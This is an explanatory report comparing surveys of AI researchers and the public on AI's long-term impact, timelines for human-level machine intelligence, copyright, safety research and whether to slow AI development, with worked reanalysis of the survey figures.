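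Researchers and the public also disagree about copyright, which was not among the 13 challenges. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Of the first group, 31% thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin recruited through email lists and social media, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely, but the difference is large. They point out that people who work on AI have a potential conflict of interest, because easier access to data can help their careers. Most of the 13 challenges concern what other people might do with AI, and researchers may find it easier to agree with the public about those than about limits on their own work.

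## Expectations of advanced AI and its dangers

The 2021 paper does not directly compare the two groups on catastrophic risk. The closest comparison is in the 2019 report, where Zhang and Dafoe set the public's answers beside those from an earlier survey of researchers. Grace and colleagues ran that survey in 2016 with 352 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Both surveys included questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which roughly means machines that outperform humans at almost all economically relevant tasks.

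### Good or bad for humanity

Members of the public picked one of five long-run outcomes for humanity or said they didn't know. About a third (34%) expected a harmful outcome, including 12% who picked "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26% expected a good outcome, including 5% who picked "extremely good", and 18% didn't know. Grace and colleagues instead asked researchers to give each outcome a probability. On average, researchers gave 27% to an extremely good outcome and 9% to an extremely bad one.

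The 12% and the 9% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is an average probability. If each of 100 people saw a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome and a 91% chance of a good one, the average would be 9%, but nobody asked to pick a single outcome would pick "extremely bad". If nine of the 100 were certain of an extremely bad outcome and the other 91 ruled it out, the average would still be 9%, but nine people would pick it. With five outcomes to choose from, someone could pick "extremely bad" while giving it little more than a 20% chance, so as many as 44 of the 100 could pick it without pushing the average above 9%.

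It is fairer to score the outcomes from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad) and compare the averages. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the researchers' average as 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, about halfway between neutral and "on balance good". Scoring the public's choices in the same way, without the people who didn't know, gives

(2 × 5 + 21 − 22 − 2 × 12) ÷ 82 ≈ −0.18

The public leaned slightly toward expecting harm from advanced AI, while researchers leaned clearly toward expecting good. This comparison is approximate because it treats each person's pick as their overall expectation.

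The researchers' gender and technical background may explain part of the difference. Among the public, 39% of men supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 25% of women. Support was 45% among people with computing experience and 23% among those without. People who supported development also tended to expect a good outcome (correlation 0.69), so a mostly male, technical group would probably be more optimistic than the public even if its members had never done AI research.

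### When it might arrive

The public's median forecast was a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, rising to 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe used Grace and colleagues' method to combine the public's answers, which gave a 50% chance by 2026. For the researchers surveyed in 2016, the date for a 50% chance was 2061.

The median of 54% is less exact than it looks. It equals the mean, which was filled in for people who answered "I don't know", whereas the quartiles (30% and 70%) look like midpoints of answer ranges. The typical person with an opinion probably thought the chances were even or somewhat better.

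The definitions also differed.

| Survey | What machines must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Public, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human | 2026 |
| Researchers, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them | 2060 |

Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap because they thought the gap was too large and had seen similar results in a July 2017 pilot survey that, they wrote, used the definition from Grace and colleagues. In the pilot, Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave a median chance of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037.

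The pilot is weaker evidence than it seems because it used a much less demanding standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition Zhang and Dafoe print for it is a computer system that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". The size of the gap is not conclusive either, because wording can move researchers' dates by decades. In a 2023 repeat of the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116.

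The 2019 researcher survey allows a better comparison because its definition was close to the public's, and researchers still said 2060. However, the public's definition compared machines with the median human, while the researchers' compared them with the median human paid to do the task. Most people can't perform surgery, so a machine could beat the median human at it and still be worse than any surgeon. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a study by Walsh in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039. The public probably expected advanced AI sooner than researchers did, though perhaps not 35 years sooner.

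The question format is unlikely to be the reason the public's forecasts were earlier than the researchers'. The public gave probabilities for fixed dates, and researchers who answered in that format made later forecasts than those who named a year for a fixed probability. If the format affected the public in the same way, it made the public's forecasts later.

Many people may have had no forecast to report. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents to a separate question about global risks were drawn to the middle option, a 40–60% chance. Someone who did the same here would appear to predict human-level machines within a decade. Technical education made little difference. The median forecast among Americans with computing or engineering degrees was a 50% chance by 2028.

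### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Researchers barely changed their overall forecast between 2016 and 2019. Combining the 2016 answers by the newer study's method gives a date of 2058, compared with 2060 in the 2019 survey. The forecast of the 49 people whose answers could be matched across both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group is so small that the change could be due to chance.

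The researchers' forecasts for particular achievements moved more. They gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 survey asked when each would be achieved publicly and the 2016 survey asked only when it would be feasible. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between people's milestone forecasts and their dates for human-level machines, which makes it doubtful that they derived one from the other.

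Researchers' early forecasts erred in both directions. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI would match a human benchmark on Atari games by late 2033, and in 2019 they moved this date to 2024. DeepMind announced this result in March 2020, about half a year after the second survey. But the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, and only two were.

More recently, people have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also guessed too low. The public's apparent change from expecting fast progress to expecting slower progress may only reflect differences in the questions. A person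 can vaguely expect human-level machines soon and still underestimate what AI will do next year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) made by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in spring 2026. Lee (2026) gives the panel's median date as 2050 in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition excludes physical work but sets a higher standard for non-physical work than the GovAI surveys did.

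Some specialist forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters changed their estimates after METR, an AI evaluation organisation, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mainly because of AI.

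Researchers' forecast dates have clearly come closer. They were more than 40 years away in 2016 and 2019, but 24 years away in both the 2023 forecast and the 2026 panel's forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether shorter timelines reflect real progress or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The evidence that progress was underestimated favours real progress, but the identical 24-year medians give some reason to suspect habit.

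The public gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost all paid work by 2028. That date has arrived and machines do not yet do so, but this doesn't refute the forecast. The researchers' date for even odds, 2060, can't be judged yet, but it looks too late.

### Why the public ranked harm from AI low

At the start of the 2018 survey, each respondent rated five of 15 global risks, including natural disasters, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. They judged how likely each was to happen within ten years and how bad it would be. A risk counted as global if it could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents rated the harmful consequences of AI, like those of synthetic biology, among the less likely and less severe risks. Yet a third of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful, and they thought it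 might well arrive within the decade.

Zhang and Dafoe offer two interpretations. The first is that the average American doesn't see AI as a substantial global risk. They point out that this view conflicts with some expert assessments of catastrophic risk, and suggest educating the public. The second is that people worry about advanced AI but expect the danger to be more than ten years away, perhaps some years after the technology arrives.

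The second reading fits the rest of the survey better. Harm from AI ranked low because people gave other risks even higher odds, not because they thought it improbable. Zhang and Dafoe calculate that if people believed the danger came only from high-level machine intelligence, their answers implied an 80% chance of global harm if it arrived within ten years. Multiplying this by the 54% chance of its arriving gives about 43%, which must be close to the likelihood people gave to harm from AI. Taken literally, the ratings implied that about eight of the 15 risks would happen within the decade.

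Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that these numbers are too high to take at face value. The order of the questions may also have mattered. People rated the global risks before reading the survey's explanation of AI, but they had probably read about several dangers of high-level machine intelligence by the time they were asked about it.

The case for educating the public also depends on which experts one consults. The machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey were more optimistic about advanced AI than the public was.

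### Research on AI safety

In 2019, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at only 2%, but Zhang and colleagues found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Some of the rise may come from a change in the definition of AI safety research. The 2019 definition covered work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions, which a researcher could want simply because it makes AI more useful.

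The public survey had no question about the priority of safety research. The closest item was a statement that AI or robots require careful management, and 82% of Americans agreed with it. People can agree with that statement without wanting safety research to take priority over other things.

### Later surveys of both groups

The difference in optimism has lasted. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of American adults and US-based AI experts, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive long-term impact. Loakman and Lin found the same pattern in 2025, though both groups were less optimistic. In their survey, 33% of the people who research or build AI and 10% of the public took a favourable view, while 51% and 77% respectively expected the long-term effect on society to be negative.

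Loakman and Lin suggest that Pew's figures are affected by response bias because its public sample came from a survey panel. Their own small convenience sample seems more prone to this bias, because people with strong views could choose to answer a survey they saw linked on Reddit or elsewhere online. Pew's percentages are the better guide to American opinion, although both surveys find a gap in the same direction.

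Neither survey shows whether the public thinks disasters are more likely than researchers do, or only that they would be worse. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about likelihood and severity separately for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they put the same questions to about 400 US registered voters and 120 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The questions covered 18 risks from advanced AI over "a decade or two", ranging from loss of privacy to human extinction.

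Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. Voters were particularly concerned about misuse, such as terrorist attacks, and they also thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did. Both groups rated existential catastrophes as less likely than economic or ethical harms but far worse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the voters were alarmist or the experts were complacent, perhaps because the experts had an incentive to play down risks from their own work.

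This comparison is more direct than the GovAI surveys allow, because both groups answered identical questions at the same time. Its weakness is the expert sample. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 people Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed took part, so unusually worried or relaxed researchers could have skewed the result.

Experts can also be optimistic overall and still expect serious accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (mid-2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Such an event would be a far smaller disaster than the extinction mentioned in the earlier surveys.

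The public is sometimes more cautious than researchers even when their forecasts are similar. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when AI might have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups, and their overall forecasts did not differ significantly, though the public thought it more likely that this would never happen. The two groups disagreed much more about what should be done.

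| Percentage who agreed | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |
| Governments should regulate them now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| Such systems are more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

Researchers and the public disagree about the danger of advanced AI, which may explain some of their disagreement about policy. But the gap over whether to build the systems at all is nearly twice as wide as the gap over danger, so researchers may also be more reluctant to restrict their own field.

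In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters were much more likely than experts to want AI development slowed down. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the question wording (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

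Researchers may be moving the same way. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but if the result is roughly right, the gap between researchers and the public over the pace of development has narrowed considerably since 2023.
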